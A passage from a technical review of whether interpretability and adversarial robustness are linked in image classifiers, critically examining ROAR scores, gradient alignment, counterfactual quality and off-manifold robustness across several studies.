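An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly. In one thought experiment, a classifier is right about every input that has a true label. A picture of a 3 could still have a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking 9, but there would be no adversarial examples because the classifier never makes a mistake.

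The difference in distance is smaller, but it matters for explanation. An attacker can use any change that works, and one that goes well past the decision boundary may fool other models too. A counterfactual that isn't the nearest one may include changes that don't affect the outcome. In Freiesleben's example, a rejected loan applicant receives an alternative application that differs from the nearest successful one only in the applicant's gender. She would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. Adversarial examples made with FGSM have this fault to an extreme degree, because FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount.

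Browne and Swift, whose 2020 paper Freiesleben discusses, do not accept these definitions and regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They think the important difference is whether the input's features mean something to people, as income does but a single pixel value does not. Freiesleben replies that others have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images, and that researchers who attack models of tabular data have developed their own methods instead of borrowing those for counterfactuals.

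The two searches can certainly return the same point. Take a linear classifier that chooses its label by the sign of w·x + b. The nearest alternative in L2 lies on the boundary, or just past it, at

x − (w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

and a search for the nearest counterfactual and a search for the smallest attack would both end there. Whether that point counts as an attack depends on its true label, which appears in neither calculation. Freiesleben thinks that for image networks it usually will be an attack. His reason is close to the off-manifold argument: the nearest alternative tends to lie where the network has seen no data and is unreliable.

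Neither view supports the argument for the hybrid. If Freiesleben is right, adversarial examples are by definition the model's mistakes, and the distance to them measures how well the model avoids mistakes. If Browne and Swift are right, an adversarial image is a counterfactual that nobody can explain in terms a person would understand, so it is a poor basis for judging interpretability.

Pisu and colleagues called these measures "model causality", which is misleading. A counterfactual shows how a model's output depends on its input, and VGG16's output depends on its input just as much as the hybrid's does. The measures don't test whether a model has learned how labels, lighting or attacks produce an image.

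### ROAR scores

ROAR is better evidence in principle, because a model's score does not depend on anyone attacking it. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to compare attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the model's output. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a filler value.
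3. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the map had found pixels that carry information about the class. Retraining matters because a network that was not trained on images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports conflicting results from a variant of ROAR without retraining. Among ResNets, only the adversarially trained models passed the test, but among simple fully connected networks, ordinary models passed too.

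Zhao and colleagues replaced 30% of the pixels with the mean of the CIFAR data. Their attribution method was integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. The ROAR score is the accuracy lost, and they take a higher score to mean better interpretability.

| Classifier | Type | ROAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid, shallow | generative | 0.741 |
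| GBY-CONV9 | generative | 0.557 |
| Hybrid, deep | generative | 0.539 |
| DBX-FC1 | discriminative | 0.496 |
| VGG16 | discriminative | 0.483 |
| GBZ-CONV9 | generative | 0.428 |
| Deep CAMA | generative | 0.246 |

They write that discriminative models had consistently lower scores than generative ones, but in the table both discriminative models scored higher than GBZ-CONV9 and deep CAMA. The generative model scored higher in 6 of the 10 possible pairings of a generative and a discriminative model. The averages are nearly the same, at 0.502 and 0.490.

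However, this measure puts Deep CAMA at a disadvantage. If the score is a plain difference in accuracy, it can't exceed the model's original accuracy minus chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, unless the retrained model does worse than chance. Deep CAMA started below 50%, so its score had to be below 0.4, which meant it would come last. Without Deep CAMA, the generative average is 0.566, but GBZ-CONV9 is still an exception.

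That exception matters because GBZ-CONV9 was the most robust of the baselines, while VGG16 and DBX-FC1 were the least robust and both scored higher than it did. If these three models and GBY-CONV9 are ranked by robustness, using Li and colleagues' PGD results to order the two weakest, the rank correlation with ROAR is −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). Adding the shallow hybrid, which comes first in both rankings, raises it to +0.4. About a quarter of all possible orderings of five models would give a correlation at least that high.

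The claimed link between ROAR and robustness therefore depends almost entirely on the shallow hybrid, whose score is strange. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5%, so losing 74.1 points would leave it with 18.4%, not far above guessing, even though 70% of each image remained and the model had been retrained. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a random 30% of pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, and their retrained network still identified 72.7% of the photographs. When they removed the 30% as a single random rectangle, it identified 43.8%. Their dataset and network were different, but telling apart 200 bird species isn't easier than telling apart CIFAR-10's ten classes.

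One possible reason is that the hybrid's VGG layers stayed frozen during ROAR, as they did in ordinary training in the 2023 design. They would then have to process images with gaps, which they had not been trained on, and retraining is meant to avoid that problem. Plain VGG16 could adapt all its layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GBZ-CONV9 also relies on VGG features and lost much less accuracy.

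### From 0.0214 to 0.741

Pisu and colleagues had already reported scores for three of these models on CIFAR-10, both for ROAR and for a companion test called KAR (keep and retrain), which replaces the least important pixels instead. A low KAR score is good, since replacing unimportant pixels should do little harm.

| Classifier | ROAR, 2023 | KAR, 2023 | ROAR, 2024 preprint | Ratio of the ROAR scores |
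| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.483 | 80 |
| GBZ-CONV9 | 0.0005 | 0.0063 | 0.428 | 856 |
| Hybrid | 0.0214 | 0.0013 | 0.741 (shallow) | 35 |

The test itself must have changed, because a switch from fractions in the first study to percentages in the second would have raised every score by the same factor. The 2023 study used a saliency map based on plain gradients, while the preprint used integrated gradients. Pisu and colleagues replaced pixels with an unspecified constant and don't give the share they replaced. If that share was very small, accuracy would hardly fall for any model.

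The gap between VGG16 and GBZ-CONV9 could easily be noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so GBZ-CONV9's score of 0.0005 corresponds to a loss of five images. At an accuracy of about 90%, the sampling error of a single measurement is 0.3 percentage points, or 30 images, and retraining a network adds more variation. The hybrid's loss of 214 images is probably too large to be noise.

The KAR column also casts doubt on the saliency maps. Replacing the "unimportant" pixels reduced VGG16's accuracy twice as much as replacing the "important" ones, and GBZ-CONV9's more than ten times as much. Assuming both tests replaced the same share of pixels, the maps for these two models were no better than a random choice of pixels, and perhaps worse. Comparing models using such maps may only show which model suits the attribution method.

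The order of the three models is nonetheless the same in both studies, with the hybrid first, VGG16 second and GBZ-CONV9 last. This gives the hybrid's high score some support, but VGG16, a discriminative network, also outscored GBZ-CONV9, a more robust generative one, both times.

### Known faults of ROAR

Rong, Leemann and colleagues found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as they explain in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. They split the information that x′ carries about the class, which determines how well a retrained network can do, into three parts:

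I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the filler is a value that ordinary pixels never take, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

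In their example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution map marks the object, and ROAR deletes it. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, but the position of the hole provides the full bit needed to identify it. The retrained network uses this to classify the image and loses no accuracy, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) similarly describes this as a spurious correlation between mask and label.

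The preprint replaces removed pixels with the CIFAR mean, which probably makes the gaps easy to find. Leakage raises accuracy after retraining and so lowers the ROAR score. It therefore can't explain the hybrid's high score, but it may have lowered the scores of models whose maps traced the object well.

Another fault works in the opposite direction. Song and colleagues showed that ROAR favours blurry maps. They smoothed attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which can't add information about the model because it uses none about the model or the image. Smoothing still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels but not one large hole.

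They also constructed a case where a map scores better after losing all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and its label equals the first pixel. The original map points to whichever pixel the model is supposed to rely on, which is equally often the first or the second. ROAR removes that pixel, and the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. A replacement map that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it makes ROAR remove the pixel that determines the label every time. Accuracy falls to 50%, which ROAR counts as a better score.

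Comparing models instead of attribution methods adds further difficulties. Song and colleagues note that earlier work had used ROAR to do this, with the same attribution method for every model. But models differ in how smooth their maps are and in how well they cope with missing pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a test that removed random patches from enlarged CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-50 changed its predictions much sooner than a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. No attribution map was involved, so the difference came from the networks. Neither network was retrained on images with gaps, and retraining might narrow the difference but need not remove it.

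A simple control would deal with much of this. For each model, one can also remove a random 30% of pixels, both scattered and in blocks, retrain, and subtract the resulting drop in accuracy from the ROAR score. If the shallow hybrid lost 70 points with random pixels missing, its score of 0.741 would reflect fragility rather than faithful maps. Zhao and colleagues report no such baseline.

### Measures that do not depend on the attack

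Testing whether interpretable models are more robust requires a measure of interpretability that an attack cannot influence. Rong and colleagues distinguish metrics based on human judgement from those that only use the model. The most direct test based on human judgement would show people a model's explanations and ask them to predict its labels for new, unaltered images. If people predicted the hybrid's labels, including the wrong ones, better than VGG16's, the hybrid would be more interpretable in the ordinary sense. Neither study of the hybrid included such a test.

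Removal tests can also be used, with better controls. Rong and colleagues' ROAD method fills the removed areas with noisy values estimated from the rest of the image, which makes the mask harder to detect. It also needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. However, ROAD still favours blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian smoothing improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Researchers would therefore have to smooth every model's maps by the same amount and compare them with random masks of similar shape.

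One can test attributions without removing anything from an image if one already knows which part determines its label. Fetaya and colleagues' pictures of digits in front of photographs would be suitable, because the label depends only on the digit. One could compare the hybrid with VGG16 by measuring how much of each model's attribution falls on the digit, provided both classify the digits accurately.

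Judging counterfactuals by their appearance instead of their distance from the original input can still be useful. Following Freiesleben's distinction, people could label each model's nearest counterfactuals without knowing the model's answer, and the score would be the share of their labels that match the model's. This score is only partly independent of robustness, because a robust model's counterfactuals involve larger changes, which leave more room for visible features. Comparing models on changes of equal size would be fairer.

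If a model has a causal graph, one can also test its variables directly. If Y represents the class in the hybrid, changing Y from "cat" to "dog" while keeping Z fixed should make the decoder draw a dog in the same pose and lighting. Deep CAMA passed a similar test when it redrew shifted digits in the centre of the image. Gradient masking could not affect the result, because the test needs only a trained decoder and people to judge the pictures.

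## Studies of interpretability and robustness in other networks

The studies of the hybrid compared a few finished models, so they can't show whether interpretability causes robustness, robustness causes interpretability, or something else causes both. Research on other networks is more informative because some of it deliberately changes one property and measures the other. Much of this research measures interpretability using the network's input gradient, or saliency map, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score of a class.

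### Robust networks have clearer gradients

An ordinary network's saliency map usually looks like noise. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the maps of adversarially trained networks show recognisable parts of the image, and called this an unexpected benefit of robustness. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the term covers several observations, including that the gradients highlight the parts of an image that matter for its class and that they can produce rough pictures. For example, repeatedly changing an image in the direction that raises the score for "horse" produces something like a horse. Doing the same with an ordinary network raises the score just as easily without producing a horse.

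Much of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained one and described the robust network's attributions as smoother. The robust network kept 64.6% accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) also reports that the maps of a robust representation look less noisy. Smoother maps are easier to look at, but they don't necessarily show more faithfully what the network relies on.

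Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. They started from a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of z·x. Its saliency map is the weight vector z, and the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

ρ(x) = |z·x| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

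where δ is the angle between the image and the map. They call the same expression the alignment of the map with the image. If an image has length 10 and makes an angle of 84° with the map, the boundary is about 1 away. At 60°, it is 5 away. For this classifier, robustness and alignment are the same quantity, so they must rise together.

However, the linear case also shows that alignment is a doubtful measure of interpretability. A linear classifier has the same map z for every image, so doubling an image's contrast by replacing x with 2x doubles its alignment without changing the map. In the earlier example with 3,072 noisy pixels, every pixel has the same weight, so the map is a featureless grey square. Yet its average alignment with images from class A is 2.8, because that is their average distance from the boundary. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against treating alignment and interpretability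 as the same thing, since alignment also depends on the colour encoding and the scaling of pixel values.

Most image networks are linear within small regions, so part of the argument carries over. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the highest class score and that of the nearest rival, and let β be the part of that difference that comes from the network's bias terms (constants added in each layer). If one treats the network as linear around x, the distance to the boundary satisfies

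distance ≤ |x·g| / ‖g‖ + |β| / ‖g‖

The first term on the right is the alignment of g with the image. When the bias term is small, a robust network must have high alignment. A network with high alignment is not necessarily robust, because its decision boundary can still be close to the image.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths of a penalty that makes networks more robust. They then attacked 1,000 images per network in three ways. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the decision boundary had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the rise levelled off.

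Within a single network, images further from the boundary had higher alignment on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet, where the map for the predicted class pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Etmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how far each network is from being linear. For photographs, a more robust network tends to have higher alignment on average, but the alignment for one photograph does not indicate how easy that photograph is to attack.

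### Better counterfactuals at the same robustness

Counterfactual images are closer to what people want from an explanation. Augustin and colleagues define one as the image within a fixed distance of the original that makes the classifier most confident in a chosen class t:

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = argmax of p(t|z) over images z with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

This is a targeted attack with a large budget. On an ordinary network, it produced very high confidence and high-frequency noise. Augustin and colleagues therefore consider robustness necessary for visual counterfactuals made directly in pixel space.

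Adversarial training alone does not prevent a network from becoming very confident about an image that shows nothing recognisable. To prevent this, the RATIO method attacks unrelated images as well as labelled ones. It takes the unrelated images from a source such as a large general collection of photographs, and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results. "Separation" is the probability that the network is more confident about a CIFAR-10 image than about an unrelated image that an attacker has altered within an L2 budget of 1.0, so 50% is chance.

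| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2, ε = 0.5 | Mean confidence on unrelated images | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, smaller training budget | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| Attacks on unrelated images only | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 81.9% |

The first two networks are equally robust, but RATIO's confidence is a much better sign that features of the class are present. Augustin and colleagues say this is why its counterfactuals are better, and that the difference is largest when the search starts from an unrelated image. Dual adversarial training showed the same pattern.

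The quality of a counterfactual also depends on the search method. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) noticed that an L2 budget changes pixels all over an ImageNet photograph, including the background, while an L1 budget (on the sum of the absolute changes) produces a few pixels in unnatural colours. They proposed an intermediate norm, L1.5, and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to rate counterfactuals for 94 target images. All the counterfactuals came from one adversarially trained ResNet-50.

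| Norm of the budget | Realistic | Shows meaningful features of the class | Subtle but understandable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The network was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the search. Even the best option looked realistic less than 40% of the time, and raters found no meaningful features of the class in over a third of their ratings. Some changes, such as turning a paddle into a bearskin hat, were too large for the budget under any of the norms. The raters judged only pictures from a robust network and did not try to predict its labels, so the study measures how good the pictures look, not how well people understand the classifier.

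The most useful explanations in this study were counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith", which revealed that ImageNet classifiers associate watermarks with these apples because of a bias in the training images. Boreiko and colleagues found this by examining a robust network. Robustness made the fault visible but did not prevent it, so a network can be robust and easy to inspect while still relying on something unrelated to the object.

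### A robust generative classifier against a softmax one

In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) adversarially trains both a generative classifier and a baseline ResNet-50 of similar total size, which is closer to the comparison that the case for generative classifiers needs. The generative classifier consists of ten small networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each learns to tell real images of its class from images of other classes that an attack has altered to resemble that class. Yin treats the output d_k(x) of network k as the log-density of class k, up to a constant, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest output.

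| | Generative | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD, L2, ε = 0.5 | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| FID of counterfactuals, 7 attack steps | 37.9 | 43.7 |
| FID of counterfactuals, 10 attack steps | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The generative classifier's counterfactuals have a lower FID, meaning they are closer to real images, and Yin concludes that this classifier is more interpretable. But the choice of search again matters about as much as the choice of model. Three more attack steps raised the softmax classifier's FID by 7.2, while the gap between the models was 5.7 or 8.5, depending on the number of steps.

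The robustness result is less certain. Yin attacked the generative classifier by looking for the change that most increased d_k for each wrong class k. An image is misclassified when d_k exceeds the output for the true class, but this attack does not try to lower that output. An attack on the difference between the two outputs might succeed more often and could erase the 2.1-point lead. Yin also used the test images to decide when to stop training, which can make a model's results look better than they should. At best, the generative classifier gives up some clean accuracy for some robust accuracy and somewhat better counterfactuals.

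### Penalising large gradients

All of these studies made a network robust and then looked at its explanations. Evidence that interpretability produces robustness would have to come from networks made more interpretable by some means that doesn't already make them robust.

Gradient regularisation, which Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2018 as a way to improve both properties, doesn't meet that condition. It adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss. For a small change δ,

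L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ δ·∇L ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ‖∇L‖₂

so a small gradient directly limits what a small attack can do, whether or not the gradient means anything to a person. Etmann and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to make their networks robust, and the increase in alignment was a by-product.

They also suggested training for alignment itself, by penalising

‖x‖² ‖∇Ψ‖² − (x·∇Ψ)²

where Ψ is a class score. This is zero when the gradient points along the image. But the first term grows with the size of the gradient, so the penalty would shrink the gradient as well as turn it. Etmann and colleagues warned that any gain in robustness could come from the shrinking.

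### Training the direction of the gradient

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided that penalty by training only the gradient's direction. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σ_t [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

where f_t is the score for class t and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make x look more like class t. The cosine ignores length. The network never receives an altered image during training.

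The difficulty is finding g. Their simplest choice picks one training image r_t for each class and uses g = r_t − x, which points from the current image towards that picture. Two variants use the average image of the class, or the nearest image from a sample of it. A more principled version uses a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(t|x) = ∇ log p(x|t) − ∇ log p(x)

and a diffusion model estimates both terms on the right for a noisy version of the image. Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level, because too little noise gave meaningless gradients and too much gave gradients unrelated to the image.

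The first test of the idea used points in a plane, all lying on one straight line in clusters that alternate between two classes. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly but drew its boundary very close to the line, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. With aligned gradients (the nearest-image variant), accuracy under PGD was 75.5%. Aligned gradients therefore reduced the network's off-manifold weakness but did not remove it. Neighbouring clusters are 45 apart and the attack could move a point by 15, so a boundary halfway between clusters would have kept accuracy near 100%.

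The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch.

| Network and training | Clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
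| ResNet-18, adversarial training in L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training in L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, gradients towards one image per class | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Transformer, gradients from a diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training in L2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

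Changing the direction of the gradients clearly made both networks more robust. On the ResNet-18, the method was worse than L2 adversarial training in both clean accuracy and L2 robustness. It did better where adversarial training works poorly, as on the transformer and on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. On STL, its accuracy was 66.0% at an L2 budget of 0.5, against 46.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Excluding the time to train the diffusion model, it was about twice as fast as adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

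Ganz and colleagues did not test specifically for gradient masking, but their results make it an unlikely explanation. The classifier is deterministic, which suits AutoAttack, and AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the L∞ budget to 16/255 cut the diffusion-guided ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.9%, well below chance, so the attack could still find adversarial examples. The network also kept more accuracy than an L2-trained one under blurring, loss of contrast and salt-and-pepper noise, none of which depends on gradients.

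Ganz and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on alignment. Higher values gave more convincing pictures and more robustness, and they concluded that the two are highly correlated, though they judged the pictures by eye. When they added their loss to adversarial training in L2, robust accuracy at the attack budget used in training rose only from 60.8% to 61.7%, which could be chance variation between training runs. Against L∞ attacks, which that network had not been trained on, it rose from 19.6% to 23.5%.

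### What the experiment changed besides interpretability

This is the best evidence that making a network's gradients more meaningful can make it more robust. The training also changes other things, so it is harder to say whether the robustness comes from the gradients being more meaningful.

If the gradient of a score points straight at r_t from everywhere, the score can depend only on the distance to r_t. A perfectly aligned network would therefore be a template matcher that compares each image with ten stored pictures. If every class used the same function of distance, the network would be a crude generative classifier, with a Gaussian p(x|t) centred on each picture. Its scores would change slowly as the image changes, even if the ten pictures were patterns of static.

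The diffusion version has a similar property. Its targets are the gradients of a generative classifier that receives noisy images. Noise hides fine detail, so the classifier can't rely on the faint patterns that attacks exploit. This may be why an ordinary network that copies its gradients is also robust, and why the gradients look meaningful.

An easy control would be to repeat the one-image version with ten fixed patterns of static as targets. The gradients would then be just as consistent but meaningless to a person. If the network became equally robust, interpretability would not be the cause. Comparing the length of the gradients before and after training would also help, since a loss that does not depend on length can still change it.

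The transformer results suggest that visibly aligned gradients aren't enough to make a network robust. Ganz and colleagues report that all their methods gave the transformer more aligned gradients than ordinary training did. But with the three simple targets, the transformer kept only 14% to 15% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 61% for the diffusion version.

The argument for the causal hybrid remains weak, because its designers ran no such experiment. If anything, the experiment supports the older idea that a good model of each class contains information that helps a classifier resist attack. An ordinary network can apparently learn some of that information during training, without running a generative model when it classifies an image.

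### Explanations as training data

Other methods use explanations in training, but their results are even harder to interpret as evidence that interpretability improves robustness. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) observes that, late in training, adversarial perturbations fall on the pixels that distinguish the class. It therefore uses a fixed saliency map of each training image to imitate adversarial training, and reports better robustness on four datasets, with larger gains from finer maps. Since the map replaces an attack, the gain may come from imitating adversarial training, whether or not the network becomes easier to understand.

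Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, trained two networks against each other. A generator alters a photograph of a healthy apple to show worm damage, or the reverse, and a classifier sorts images into "healthy", "damaged" and "fake". The difference between the original and the altered image serves as the explanation, and the altered images serve as extra training data. The researchers report improved robustness to PGD on apple images. However, the generator's images are made to fool the classifier as well as to look realistic, so training on them is also a form of adversarial training, and the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the attacks.

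The network in the third row of the RATIO table never trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Instead, it learned to stay uncertain about unrelated images, even under attack, and it still kept 52.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Augustin and colleagues explain that this training stops spurious features from changing the network's confidence. The result fits the idea that a classifier is harder to fool when only real features of a class make it confident, although its training again included attacks.

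### Off-manifold robustness as a common cause

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation in which neither property causes the other. Suppose that real images lie on a surface with few dimensions. At any image, one can split the gradient of a class score into a part along the surface, ∇_on, and a part at right angles to it, ∇_off. Adding a little random noise u changes the score by about u·∇f, so the average squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If one keeps only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, the average squared change is proportional to ‖∇_off f‖². The share of the network's sensitivity that comes from leaving the surface is therefore

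‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

This ratio also measures how far the gradient is from lying along the surface. Their first theorem states that, for very small noise, a network is relatively insensitive to noise that moves an input off the surface if and only if its gradients lie nearly along the surface.

A gradient in a random direction would score low on this measure. By the earlier estimate, the surface of CIFAR-10 images has about 35 dimensions, while the full pixel space has 3,072, so only about 1% of the gradient's squared length would lie along the surface. An attacker could follow the rest of the gradient off the surface to images unlike any real photograph, and a person looking at the gradient would see mostly noise.

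Srinivas and colleagues divide a real image into the signal, which carries information about the class, and the distractor, which does not and can include the background. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier contain no distractor part, and they conjecture that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lack this part.

Their explanation of why robust training produces such gradients is less formal. Because the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, a penalty on its size splits into two:

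‖∇f‖² = ‖∇_on f‖² + ‖∇_off f‖²

The network can't tell the training images apart without the first part, so shrinking it reduces accuracy. The second part does nothing for real images, so training can remove it with almost no loss of accuracy.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at many strengths, and repeated each with ten random seeds. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As a stand-in for ideal gradients, they used those of a diffusion model's log-density, and they scored the resemblance with an automatic measure of visual similarity. As the strength of robust training increased, the networks went through three stages:

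- Networks with little or no robust training were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate strength, sensitivity off the surface had fallen while sensitivity along it had hardly changed. These networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most like the diffusion model's.
- With excessive strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less meaningful again.

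The last stage is evidence against the claim that robustness and interpretability always rise together, because making a network even less sensitive at that point makes its gradients less interpretable. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that benchmarks should distinguish the two kinds of robustness.

They also added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This is a stronger test than the others because the researchers knew which pixels mattered.

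The account has limits, some of which Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. They have not proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, the diffusion model is only a proxy for a Bayes-optimal classifier, and the similarity measure is an automatic substitute for human judgement. Off-manifold robustness also differs from robust accuracy. In the earlier example with 3,072 noisy pixels, every pixel is signal and the classifier is Bayes-optimal, so its gradient is ideal by this theory, yet a small shift of every pixel still makes it misclassify the input.

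If the account is broadly right, a classifier with accurate class densities should have meaningful gradients and resist attacks that move inputs off the surface. A generative classifier's interpretability and robustness would then both result from modelling the data well, and a correlation between them would not be a reason to expect that improving one by other means would improve the other.

### Features that are meaningful but fragile

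Researchers in this field often assume that attacks exploit patterns people can't understand. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust" features, which help to predict the class but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. Robust training makes a network ignore these features, which would explain both its lower accuracy on clean images and its clearer gradients.

In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) argue that robust training also removes features that people do understand. They used a diffusion model to turn an image into a nearby image of another class, without using the classifier under test. The method pulls the image towards the original at every denoising step, so the result changes as little as possible. They made 20 counterfactuals for each of 10,000 training images, on CIFAR-10 and on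 SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then compared these counterfactuals with the behaviour of networks trained against L2 attacks of various sizes.

Robust networks were more likely to misclassify an unaltered training image, or to classify it with less confidence, if its counterfactuals were close to it. The distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. When given the counterfactuals themselves, the networks often assigned the original image's label, having become insensitive to changes that were meant to turn the image into a different class.

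On SVHN, many counterfactuals were about 1.0 from their originals, and training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the two facts may be related. This is plausible because if two images of different classes are 1.0 apart, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can move both to their midpoint, where no single label can be right for both.

It is less certain whether the fragile features were meaningful. Yeats and colleagues tested the counterfactuals by checking whether an ordinary network assigned them to the intended class, which it usually did. But ordinary networks also respond to changes that people can't see, so this result doesn't prove that a person would see the new class. Having people label a sample of the counterfactuals would be a much better check. On SVHN, the researchers could see that the method had failed in some cases. The study also covers only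 one network architecture, one attack and the L2 norm.

If the finding holds up, robust training makes explanations worse as well as reducing accuracy. A person would want an explanation to mention the small stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, but a network that has learned to ignore small changes can't base its answer on that stroke. Its gradients may look clearer partly because it uses fewer of the features that distinguish similar classes.

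Yeats and colleagues also turned their method into a classifier. It generates counterfactuals of a test image for every class and picks the class whose counterfactuals are closest to the image on average. This is a form of analysis by synthesis, and the generated images show what the classifier compared. The classifier reached about 85% accuracy on 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but clean accuracy alone does not show whether such a transparent classifier is also robust.
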